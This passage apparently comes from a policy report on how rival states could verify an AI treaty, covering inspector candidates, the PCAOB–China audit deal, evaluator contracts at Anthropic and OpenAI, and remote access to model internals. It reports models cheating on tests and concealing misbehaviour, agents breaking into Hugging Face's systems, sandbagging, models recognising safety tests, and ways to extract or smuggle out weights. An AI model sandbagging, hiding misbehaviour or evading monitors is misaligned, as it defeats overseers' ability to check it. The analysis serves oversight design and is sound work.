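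Cloud companies could take on a smaller job. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which developers notify an authority before training a highly capable model, and computing providers confirm the notification before renting out the chips. The provider would not need to see the weights. This check works less well where the developer owns the data centre, or where the cloud company builds competing models.

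### A centre staffed by both rivals

Brazil and Argentina, which both had secretive nuclear programmes, set up a joint inspection agency in 1991. It still operates, alongside the IAEA, and sends each country's inspectors to the other's sites. With a similar AI centre, the rivals would not need to find an outsider they both trust, since each side's staff would watch the other's. The staff could work in the jointly built data centre that the UN board has suggested.

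The two South American governments were already moving closer together when they founded their agency, but the United States and China are not. A better comparison may be the centre in Moscow where American and Russian officers were to share warnings of missile launches. The two countries agreed to build it in 2000, but it never opened. Even the AI incident channel that American and Chinese officials discussed in September 2026 was not yet working by mid-November, according to VOA, and the governments were relying largely on direct contact between senior officials.

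Joint staff may also wait for orders. The Straits Times reports that Chinese officials refused to answer American calls during the "spy balloon" incident of February 2023. It quotes Carla Freeman of the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies as saying that Chinese officials prefer not to communicate with Washington until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days or longer. If both teams had to sign every certificate, either government could block a release by staying silent. The annex could instead let the sealed program issue the certificate automatically after, say, five days, unless one team files a specific objection.

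### Sending your own inspectors

The rivals could also inspect each other directly. Scher and colleagues cite the INF and START treaties on nuclear missiles, which made each party responsible for verifying the other's compliance. State B would find its own inspectors easiest to trust, but they are also the ones State A would fear most.

The United States and China have already argued over who may examine company accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), an American non-profit corporation that Congress created in 2002, inspects the firms that audit companies on American stock exchanges. Its inspectors read the audit papers, in which the auditors record what they checked and why they accepted the company's figures. For years the Chinese authorities restricted the inspectors' access to the papers of Chinese companies. China's rules required auditors to keep the papers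 in the country, and a securities law that took effect in 2020 also barred foreign regulators from gathering evidence directly in China. Officials said that some papers might contain state secrets, which was plausible because the auditor of a state oil company could well see details of reserves or government contracts.

Congress created pressure for a deal with a December 2020 law that would ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. About 200 Chinese companies were at risk. In December 2021 the board formally reported that the authorities in mainland China and Hong Kong were preventing complete inspections.

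The board signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry on 26 August 2022. By the board's account, it had three main terms:

1. The PCAOB alone chooses which audit firms, audits and possible violations to examine, without consulting the Chinese authorities.
2. Its inspectors see complete audit papers, with nothing blacked out, and can keep the information they need. They may only view certain sensitive items, such as personal data.
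3. They can interview, and take testimony from, everyone who worked on the audits.

The Chinese regulator described the arrangement with a different emphasis, saying that the American side would obtain the papers through Chinese authorities and that Chinese officials would take part in the interviews. Each government could therefore tell its public that it had protected what mattered. Two weeks before the signing, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, had announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Their departure probably made the deal easier, because it meant the PCAOB could not inspect some of the most sensitive future audits.

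More than 30 PCAOB staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong, from September to November 2022. They examined eight audits, four by KPMG's firm in mainland China and four by PwC's in Hong Kong. In December the board announced that it had obtained complete access and withdrew its finding of obstruction. Its reports, published in May 2023, describe serious deficiencies in all four KPMG audits and three of the four by PwC. In those audits, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, though the companies' accounts were not necessarily false. The board called the rates unacceptable but said that high rates were not unexpected in a first inspection.

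The inspections continued in later years, and by the end of 2024 the board had not reported a new obstruction. The arrangement still depends on the threat of a trading ban. Congress has shortened the period before a ban from three years to two, and a new finding of obstruction would restart that period. American politics could also disrupt the arrangement. In 2025 Republicans in the House of Representatives tried to abolish the board and give its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which might have had to negotiate access again. The proposal was removed from the bill in the Senate.

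The most useful feature of the deal for AI may be that the Americans checked the work of an auditor who had already gone through the Chinese companies' files, rather than going through the files themselves. Under the invented clause, State A could hire an audit firm to run the sealed test, and State B's inspectors could then read the firm's records, compare the hashes and question its staff without access to the weights. The inspectors could catch careless or dishonest testing this way, but they would find it harder to catch a model that failed the questions on purpose, because the auditor's records would look normal.

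The deal also depended on leverage that an AI treaty might lack. Chinese companies wanted American investors' money, and Washington could cut off their access to it on its own. State B would need something that State A wants about as much, such as chips, a market for its models, or the right to carry out the same inspections in return.

### Dividing the job

These are rough ratings for an agreement between the United States and China, as relations stand in late 2026.

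| Candidate | Acceptable | Able | Keeps secrets | Hard to coerce | Lasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International agency | Fair | Poor at first | Fair | Fair | Good |
| Neutral state | Fair | Poor | Fair | Poor | Good |
| National institutes | Poor | Good | Good | Poor | Fair |
| Non-profit evaluators | Poor | Good | Fair | Poor | Poor |
| Audit firms | Fair | Fair | Good | Poor | Good |
| Joint centre | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair | Poor |
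| Own inspectors | Fair | Good | Poor | Good | Fair |

No candidate meets every requirement, but the two states can divide the job among several. For the invented clause, a joint team could guard the sealed computer and watch each test, while State B's own inspectors read the records afterwards. A small permanent secretariat in a third country could store the hashes and certificates and count how many models State A has submitted. It would never hold the weights or the questions, so a country with few AI specialists could host it, and a spy who broke in would find little of value.

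The joint team would still need specialists who can tell when a model is failing on purpose. Many of them work for AI developers, including State A's, and State B would have to decide whether to accept people who might return to those companies.

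## Setting terms for examiners inside an AI company

The examiners whom State A and State B accept will need a contract before they enter State A's laboratory. The closest precedents are the agreements between American AI companies and outside evaluators, especially METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests what advanced models can do with little human help.

After Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would give such evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic announced its terms for METR on 15 October. OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November, on terms that disappointed many safety researchers.

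A contract of this kind has five main clauses:

- Scope: what the examiners may investigate, and for how long.
- Access: which files, systems and people they can reach.
- Confidentiality: what they must keep secret, and how.
- Redaction: what the company may cut from their report, and whether they can object.
- Publication: whether the company can block or rewrite the rest.

Terms that give an examiner full access do little for the public if another clause lets the company forbid the report. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* explains that these terms are hard to negotiate because the information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can be the same information an outsider needs to judge a model's risks.

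### Scope

The narrowest contracts give an outsider one task. METR's *Updates* lists two exercises from 2026 in which a METR employee spent three weeks attacking a company's system for monitoring its own AI agents. One was at Anthropic and the other at OpenAI, where someone from the non-profit Redwood Research also took part. The testers found new vulnerabilities in both systems. A task like this has a clear end, but a company that helps to choose it can steer the examiner away from the problems that worry the company most.

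OpenAI's November agreements are wider but still limited. The newsletter thezvi quotes the company's announcement and Apollo's terms at length, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes each assignment.

| Assessor | Assignment | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
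| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run at first |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs, using the model's internal workings | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo has the most precise assignment. It will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert OpenAI's controls, whether demanding tests bring out such behaviour, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. These are good questions for an examiner because OpenAI claims reassuring answers to all four, and evidence could prove any of them wrong.

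METR has a narrower remit but more freedom within it. It will set its own priorities in looking for misbehaviour within a single run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed something broader. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* covers three subjects: whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misbehaviour, whether a company's agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. OpenAI and METR have agreed in principle on another assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on its scope.

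As thezvi points out, none of the four assignments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Anthropic's agreement does better here because it lets METR report on the company's practices and incidents as well as on the risks from its models.

But a broad scope needs a lot of people, and Anthropic has let in six. Anthropic compared them to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says the comparison works against the company, because large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and a decades-old process. Six people who must both read the company's internal documents and design their own tests will leave many of those documents unread.

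In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood, then had so much material to examine at OpenAI that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes this admission as a reason to doubt that the study was complete. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) Where there is a lot of material, a contract could set a minimum number of examiners or require the report to list what they did not reach.

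### Access

Before the autumn, outside evaluators mostly tested models from a distance. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had given assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the versions it was considering for launch. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 without working inside the company. It could send questions over the internet to the final model and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. It could also read the model's raw written reasoning, and OpenAI answered a questionnaire.

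METR explained in its own report why this wasn't enough. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tests and concealed some misbehaviour, and METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported it. But if a later model appeared to misbehave less, outsiders would not know whether it had improved or had learned to avoid the monitors. METR wrote that a traditional pre-release evaluation could not settle this, because doing so requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

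Anthropic's October terms provide much of that access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which follows a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic is encouraging its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

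Most evaluators will get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

1. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of the company's August risk report on these terms.
2. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic may redact their reports, and they may challenge the redactions in public.
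3. Third-tier evaluators have employee-like access, with similar publication rights. METR is the only one so far.

A new evaluator could in principle earn better terms, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the review. But Anthropic makes that decision, so an evaluator that wants more access has a reason to be agreeable.

Accounts of the METR agreement differ on how it treats confidential information. The longer Reuters report lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, a shorter version of the same news, instead lists customer data, privileged information and certain architecture details as grounds for redaction. The difference matters because METR can judge whether the architecture details affect a model's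 safety if it can read them, even if it can't publish them. Otherwise, it can only tell the public that there is a gap.

OpenAI's assessors can see some of what its researchers use, including checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and documentation, "based on what each evaluation needs". In Apollo's case, OpenAI may withhold material because of security risks, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, the last of which can be interpreted fairly broadly. Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

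Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected to these terms in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, and that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

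OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees. In its announcement, OpenAI presents the rules as a way to balance deep access with security, confidentiality and the independence of the work. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

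These are fair reasons for starting small, and four limited studies are much better than none. But the critics are right about the promise, because ordinary employees aren't limited to a list of colleagues they may talk to, and they can usually read the company's internal chat.

An access clause should also let examiners return for missing material. OpenAI first planned the Hugging Face investigation as a two-day visit. It grew to six days over three visits, and Reuters reports that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. Under a fixed two-day contract, they would have written their report from the incomplete set.

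### Confidentiality

The companies worry that people who work inside one laboratory could carry its methods to another. Reuters describes two precautions under discussion: having company employees observe the embedded evaluators as they work, and barring those evaluators from working at another laboratory at the same time. Either would make leaks less likely, but an engineer may be less frank with a colleague watching, and a ban would further reduce the small number of qualified people available to examine a frontier model.

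Evaluators can also protect secrets from their own colleagues. As of February 2026, METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed". The most restricted level covers models that a developer has not announced. Only the researchers evaluating such a model may know what it can do, when the tests will take place, or which company made it.

The system relies on habits as well as locks:

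- Each unannounced model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use it even when everyone in the conversation knows the real name, and they call the developer the "playful-panda lab".
- Only the researchers on an evaluation can run the model or see its answers, and they work in a separate, hidden copy of METR's testing code.
- The level of confidentiality appears at the start of the names of documents and chat channels, so nobody has to remember it.
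- New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

METR lists several easy ways to reveal confidential information by mistake. A calendar entry can appear on the screen outside a meeting room. A bet on a public prediction market can reveal what an employee knows. Even saying "we don't have access to that model" is a mistake, because if staff say so whenever it is true, people can infer from a refusal to comment that they do have access.

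METR also restricts which programs can run on its computers, monitors its logs for signs of a break-in and has its security tested at least once a year. Earlier in 2026, attackers nevertheless stole a key that gave access to public models, and they later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Its precautions seem well suited to guarding against careless conversations and ordinary criminals, but an intelligence service could try to recruit one of the few people who know what "playful-panda" refers to.

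### Redaction

A company has good reasons to remove some things from a report, such as instructions that would help a criminal or a training method that would help a competitor. It may also be tempted to remove something embarrassing and call it a trade secret. The public can't tell which removals are justified, so someone who has read the original report has to judge them.

METR did this for an Anthropic report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models might sabotage people's work. As METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes, the company supplied the report both with and without its redactions and asked METR to comment publicly on the cuts. METR considered four things:

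1. What kind of material Anthropic had removed, and how much.
2. Whether the reasons it gave in public were sound.
3. Whether the cuts struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's.
4. Whether any of the missing material affected METR's disagreements with the report.

METR found the redactions small and, on balance, justified. They covered details of how Anthropic filters its data, trains its models and changes them between generations, along with the status of some internal research. Anthropic marked each cut where it occurred. METR valued this because readers could be confident that nobody had altered the text elsewhere. METR did ask for a summary of some missing evidence about how far Opus 4 differed from earlier models. The final report added some detail, including that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power, but still omitted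 the estimate itself.

OpenAI's earlier arrangements also allowed disclosure. When readers asked about METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, Sato replied on METR's behalf that the redactions were details of a checklist OpenAI had filled in, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He said none of them affected METR's conclusions.

The agreements of autumn 2026 make this kind of openness a right. Anthropic can require only narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly describe and dispute them without revealing the redacted text. Apollo has comparable rights at OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removal affects its conclusions.

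Suppose Apollo finds that a monitor missed 40 of 100 staged attempts to deceive it, and OpenAI removes both numbers from the report because they would help an attacker. Apollo could still write that the monitor performed badly and that the missing figures are its main evidence. Readers would learn Apollo's conclusion and how much of the evidence is hidden, but they would have to trust Apollo that the hidden evidence supports the conclusion.

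### Publication

For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. Both sides informally understood that this review was only for confidential information, and METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. Still, METR warned readers that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and told them not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

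An evaluator that depends on a company's cooperation can still criticise that company. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case about the risks of AI automating research and development. The case rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, which in METR's view provided little evidence about the overall risk. The review suggests that Anthropic was willing to tolerate criticism, but a company's tolerance may not last, so a written right to publish is worth having.

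Two people told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports as late as 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed. Anthropic said the sources' account did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Under the terms Anthropic announced a week later, it cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents or practices.

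Under an unusual rule in OpenAI's agreement with Apollo, Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it (confirms it in an official statement) or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This kind of attestation is only the company's word, and is unrelated to the signed statements that chips produce, which are also called attestations.

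There is a sensible case for the rule, since an engineer chatting over lunch may be wrong or may be guessing about another team's work. But the rule also gives OpenAI some control over whether awkward facts are reported. If an engineer mentions that somebody switched a monitor off for a week, and Apollo has no access to that week's logs, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The three dismissed researchers argue that the agreements' structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants.

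Transluce and Goodfire, also assessors, work under other limits. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though a company may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but it is working mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi compares its role to contract work.

Some pressure on evaluators comes from outside the contract. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after hearing from OpenAI, though they said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They also admitted weighing the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. A right to publish doesn't remove that worry, because the company can still choose not to invite evaluators back.

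More than 200 researchers have signed a letter setting out minimum conditions for evaluators, including independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. METR's October proposal adds private interviews with staff and prompt publication. No law requires companies to accept either list.

### What the White House accord requires

In late September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document includes independent evaluation as one of four safety measures. OpenAI describes its commitment as accepting independent assessments of its safety controls, so outside examiners are supposed to look at how a company manages its models as well as the models themselves.

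Reuters notes that the accord does not explain how to conduct these reviews. It leaves all five clauses to the companies and the evaluators they choose. A company could claim to comply by admitting six people with employee-level access, or by hiring one firm for six weeks and keeping the right to approve its report.

OpenAI cites its November agreements as support for its commitments under the accord. thezvi finds that plausible, but is troubled that the company did not mention Altman's stronger promise. Trump has called the accord "morally binding". Because it is voluntary, an evaluator that a company shuts out could complain publicly but could not use the accord to regain access.

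### If the reader were a rival state

All these contracts are written on the assumption that the public, or perhaps a domestic regulator, will read the result. Under the invented clause, the reader is State B, which has reason to suspect both the company and the government behind it, so each of the five clauses would have to change.

The treaty's annex, not the company, would set the scope. It would be harder to give the examiners METR's freedom to choose its own priorities. State B would want this freedom to help catch a model that fails on purpose, but State A would see a rival's representatives exploring its best laboratory. The states might agree on a list of warning signs, such as a sudden drop in the model's chemistry scores, that would trigger a limited investigation.

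Access would have to be a legal duty for as long as the invented clause lasts, because a four-month pilot is no use to State B once it ends. State A would also need powers over its own ministries, because a company can't admit examiners to a classified system that its customer runs. State B would not want its examiners to work on laptops supplied by State A, but State A would probably not let them bring their own.

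METR's main confidentiality duty is to protect the companies' secrets. A treaty examiner would have to do that and also keep State B's questions from the laboratory's staff, including any who were watching the examiners work. Codenames would hide little, since both states would know whose model was being examined.

State B could not rely on an evaluator from State A to vouch for redactions. One solution is for examiners from both states to read the full report inside the building and sign a statement that the cuts do not affect the result. They could also record a hash of the full text in case of a later dispute. METR could safely tell the public which subjects Anthropic had redacted, but between rival states, spies could use such a description as a list of things to steal. The annex would therefore have to specify in advance which categories of redaction are permitted and how they may be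 described.

State B would usually receive a certificate instead of a published report, and State A would have no right to approve the certificate. State A could not confirm what an employee told the examiners by issuing an official statement, because State B doubts State A's word. The examiners could use the conversation only as a lead to logs or files that they could check for themselves.

Private interviews may be the hardest term to agree on. An OpenAI employee who says too much to an assessor risks losing their job. An engineer in State A who tells State B's examiner about a hidden model could go to prison for espionage, so State B would want the treaty to guarantee immunity. State A would object that examiners could use private interviews to recruit its engineers as spies.

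## Letting outsiders study weights they cannot copy

State A could let foreign examiners study the model without admitting them to its laboratory. The weights would stay on a server, and the examiners would send requests from a guarded room or over a network. The requests the server accepts would determine what the examiners could learn.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave this kind of arrangement its name. Shevlane's starting point was that a developer can let people use a model without giving them a file they can copy. Publishing only part of the file works badly. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. It was unusable until users found substitute code online, which gave them the complete chatbot. Shevlane was mainly worried about misuse by customers, but he also suggested letting academics run tests on a private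 model's internals without getting a copy of the model.

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, examined what outside academics would need. They reviewed 66 safety papers, interviewed 12 researchers, and sorted the requests into five kinds: getting output from the model, training it further, inspecting its internals, changing them, and obtaining background information such as training data and checkpoints. None of the 25 papers on how models work inside relied solely on a developer's online interface. Missing background information could also lead researchers to wrong conclusions. One author attributed a model's behaviour to a training method that the developer turned out not to have used.

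In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue against audits that rely on queries alone. An auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and so misses rare failures, including backdoors (bad behaviour that a secret phrase sets off). *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends queries as the necessary minimum, because they show how the system behaves and expose less of it. Both arguments apply to the invented clause, because State B needs queries to get a score but can't learn from them alone whether State A trained the model to fail.

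An experiment at Anthropic in 2025 compared levels of access fairly directly. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting flaws in the programs that grade AI answers, and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send queries, failed. The experiment covered only one model and four teams. It also doesn't show how much the weights alone would have helped, because searching the training data helped the successful teams.

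### From answers to activations

Writers on audits usually call query-only access "black-box", partial access to internals "grey-box" and full access "white-box", but they disagree about what belongs in each category. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning (training a finished model further on chosen examples) as white-box. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts it in a separate category, "outside-the-box", along with source code and training data. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), grey-box access covers logs and system prompts but no internals. Two states that agreed to "grey-box access" would soon disagree about what it covered, so the annex should list the permitted operations instead.

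The first operation is asking questions and reading the answers. This can prove that a model has an ability, but can't easily prove that it lacks one. The examiner learns more from a version without refusals, and even more from the model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Apollo told GPT-5.5 that high scores might block its release or lead to the removal of some of its knowledge. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, but in 52% of these runs its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it had identified the situation as a safety test, which Apollo could not have seen from the answers alone. None of the comparison runs showed such signs.

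The developer takes on new risks at this first step too. An examiner could use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to plan a cyberattack. The model's written reasoning could also help a competitor train its own model, and OpenAI has cited competitive advantage as one reason for hiding this reasoning from ordinary users.

The next step is to show the examiner the probabilities behind each answer. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, turns the scores into probabilities, and picks one token. An examiner who sees the probabilities can tell that the model had a 30% chance of giving a dangerous answer without having to ask the same question hundreds of times. The probabilities can also expose a model's clumsy attempt to fail a test on purpose. On four-option questions, a model without the relevant knowledge would give the right answer a probability of about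 25% on average. A model that averaged 2% would have to be identifying the right answers to avoid them.

Probabilities also reveal something about the model's design. Suppose the last layer of a model turns an internal list of 4,096 numbers into scores for 100,000 tokens. Every set of 100,000 scores is then a mixture of the same 4,096 patterns. Someone who collects 5,000 sets can use linear algebra to count the patterns, which gives the model's width, and can also recover much of the last layer. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2024 attack in which Nicholas Carlini and others extracted the last layer of two older OpenAI models this way for under $20. The attack does not recover the other layers, but companies have become careful about sharing probabilities. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) identifies no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1,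 both now old, that offers full probabilities or lets users choose which tokens to see them for.

Fine-tuning is probably the most useful operation for catching a model that fails on purpose. Teaching a model chemistry takes many examples, but restoring chemistry that the developer has trained it to hide often takes only a few. In a 2025 study, Zora Che and others tested models whose makers had tried to remove harmful knowledge, and undid the best removal methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning.

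Under the invented clause, the examiners could train a copy of State A's model on 200 chemistry questions that are not in the sealed test, then run the test again. If the score rose from 150 to 600, the model probably already knew most of the answers. State A might object that the training had taught it the chemistry. To help settle this, the examiners could train a public model of similar size on the same 200 questions. If the training alone caused the rise, the public model's score should rise by about as much.

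The examiners have now made a more hazardous model than the one they came to check. The altered copy has to stay on the server until someone deletes it, and the method for making it needs protection too. Fine-tuning a large model also takes chips and engineers that most evaluators lack. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that when the company tested how dangerous a criminal could make its downloadable gpt-oss models, it asked outsiders to review its fine-tuning experiments rather than repeat them. Their comments led OpenAI to change the final procedure, but the outsiders were still reviewing the company's own work.

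The deepest access lets examiners read and change activations, the numbers a model calculates from its fixed weights as it processes each piece of text. An examiner can train a small program, called a probe, to predict something from the activations, such as whether the model represents the right answer internally when it gives a wrong one. To test whether the activations the probe uses affect the model's answer or only correlate with it, the examiner can set some of them to zero, or replace them with values from another question, and see whether the answer changes.

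Letting examiners read activations carries the most serious risk of theft short of giving them the weights. According to Charnock and colleagues, activations and gradients (which show how changing each weight would affect the result) make it easier to reverse-engineer a model and perhaps recover some of its weights. But Bucknall and Trager point out that a researcher can train a probe without viewing the exact values it works on. The server could run the probe and return only its accuracy.

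In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* described outsiders' access to model internals as "currently highly limited". The embedded evaluators who entered Anthropic and OpenAI that autumn may see more, but they work inside the companies.

### Sending the experiment to the model

A public service in the United States already lets outsiders experiment on the internals of large models from their own computers. Researchers use the service, a Northeastern University project called the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) and funded by the US National Science Foundation, through a free program called NNsight. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that uses a small Llama model from Meta. The researcher gives the model the words "The truth is the" and forces three of its neurons to a high value. This reverses the meaning of what the model writes next, so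 it may produce "lie" instead of "truth".

A remote experiment goes like this:

1. The researcher writes the experiment in Python. Their computer has an outline of the model's structure, without the weights.
2. NNsight does not run the code yet. It turns it into a list of linked operations, such as "read this value", "change that one" and "save the result".
3. The list travels to NDIF, which passes it to machines that already have the model loaded. If the model is too big for one machine, several hold a slice of the weights each, and all of them receive the whole list.
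4. The model starts processing the words. When it reaches the chosen layer, the machines set the three neurons to 10, and the calculation continues from there.
5. NDIF sends back only the values that the researcher marked for saving.

The change applies only to that run, so many people can share a model without interfering with each other's work. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrast this with Garçon, an internal system at Anthropic that lets researchers run any code they like. That makes sharing a model unsafe, so each user needs a separate copy. A list of standard operations should be easier than arbitrary code for a suspicious host to check before running it, though NDIF's designers focused mostly on cost and convenience.

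NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists four of the models on offer: the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the older GPT-J and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell. Users can ask for others to be loaded, including checkpoints. Anyone can download the weights of all these models, but the service is attractive because few universities have the hardware to run the largest ones. It is free, but users must have an American affiliation or collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*, so a Chinese examiner would need an American partner.

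NDIF has little reason to stop users from taking the weights, because they are public, but a service for closed models would have to prevent this. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider such a service technically feasible and encourage companies to try it. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) suggests three protections: contracts that forbid extracting the weights, a limit on how much data can leave, and a host that does not compete with the developer.

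The weights of the largest Llama model take up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each. If outgoing data were limited to 1 gigabyte a day, a thief would need more than two years to copy them, and the operator would have plenty of time to notice. The same limit would also restrict honest researchers. This Llama has 126 layers, and each passes on a list of 16,384 numbers for every token. Saving all of those lists takes about 4 megabytes per token, so researchers could export them for only about 240 tokens a day, or one long paragraph. They would have to do their analysis on the server and take away summaries, which a developer worried about theft would also prefer.

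The server would also have to refuse any request to save the weights, even a disguised one. An examiner could hide a few thousand weights in the decimal places of a harmless-looking table. Choosing a host is harder. A neutral host would need a copy of the weights, but if State A hosted the server, its engineers could read State B's tests. Secure enclaves are meant to hide the tests from those engineers.

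*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, offers a matrix of access types and their risks, and recommends that access expire after a set time. But the full paper (RUSI, 2026) considers only evaluation companies and independent researchers. It leaves out government regulators, the kind of examiner a treaty would probably send.

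### What health and census researchers already do

Statisticians solved a similar problem years ago. Health and census records are useful to researchers, but a copy on a stolen laptop could expose millions of people. Many governments therefore keep the records in a secure data centre and require researchers to run their analyses there.

Ben Goldacre's group at Oxford and its partners built OpenSAFELY, a strict version of this, in 2020 to study Covid-19. It works on the records of nearly everyone registered with a family doctor in England. The records stay in the data centres of the companies that already store them for the doctors. A researcher writes an analysis using invented patient data, publishes the code, and submits it to run on the real records, which the researcher never sees. The results stay inside the secure system until two trained checkers have looked for anything that could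 identify a patient, such as a table showing that three people in one town had a rare disease. OpenSAFELY also keeps a public log of every analysis. Its first large study covered 17 million adults and appeared within months of the start of the pandemic.

The US Census Bureau relies more on screening researchers and holding them to secrecy. Outside researchers who want individual records must pass a background check and swear a lifelong oath of secrecy, which carries up to five years in prison if broken. They can then work directly with the records, in which codes replace names, but the bureau's staff review the results before releasing them.

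State A and State B could adopt much of this. State A could supply a small public model with the same interface as the real one, so State B's examiners can debug their code before the test, as OpenSAFELY's researchers do with invented patients. A checker from each state could review every result. A log of hashes would let both states prove later which requests had run, without publishing State B's questions.

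The checkers would have a harder job than those at OpenSAFELY, who know what a dangerous result looks like and have rules for hiding any count below a certain size and rounding the rest. No one has an equivalent rule for activations. A table of 500 probe results might be harmless or might reveal a valuable design choice, and only a specialist in that kind of model could tell.

### Copying a model through its answers

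The comparison with health records fails completely when the model's ordinary answers are worth stealing. Nobody can rebuild patients' records from a table of death rates by age, but a developer can train a new model on an existing model's answers, a method called distillation, and get some of the same abilities without access to the weights.

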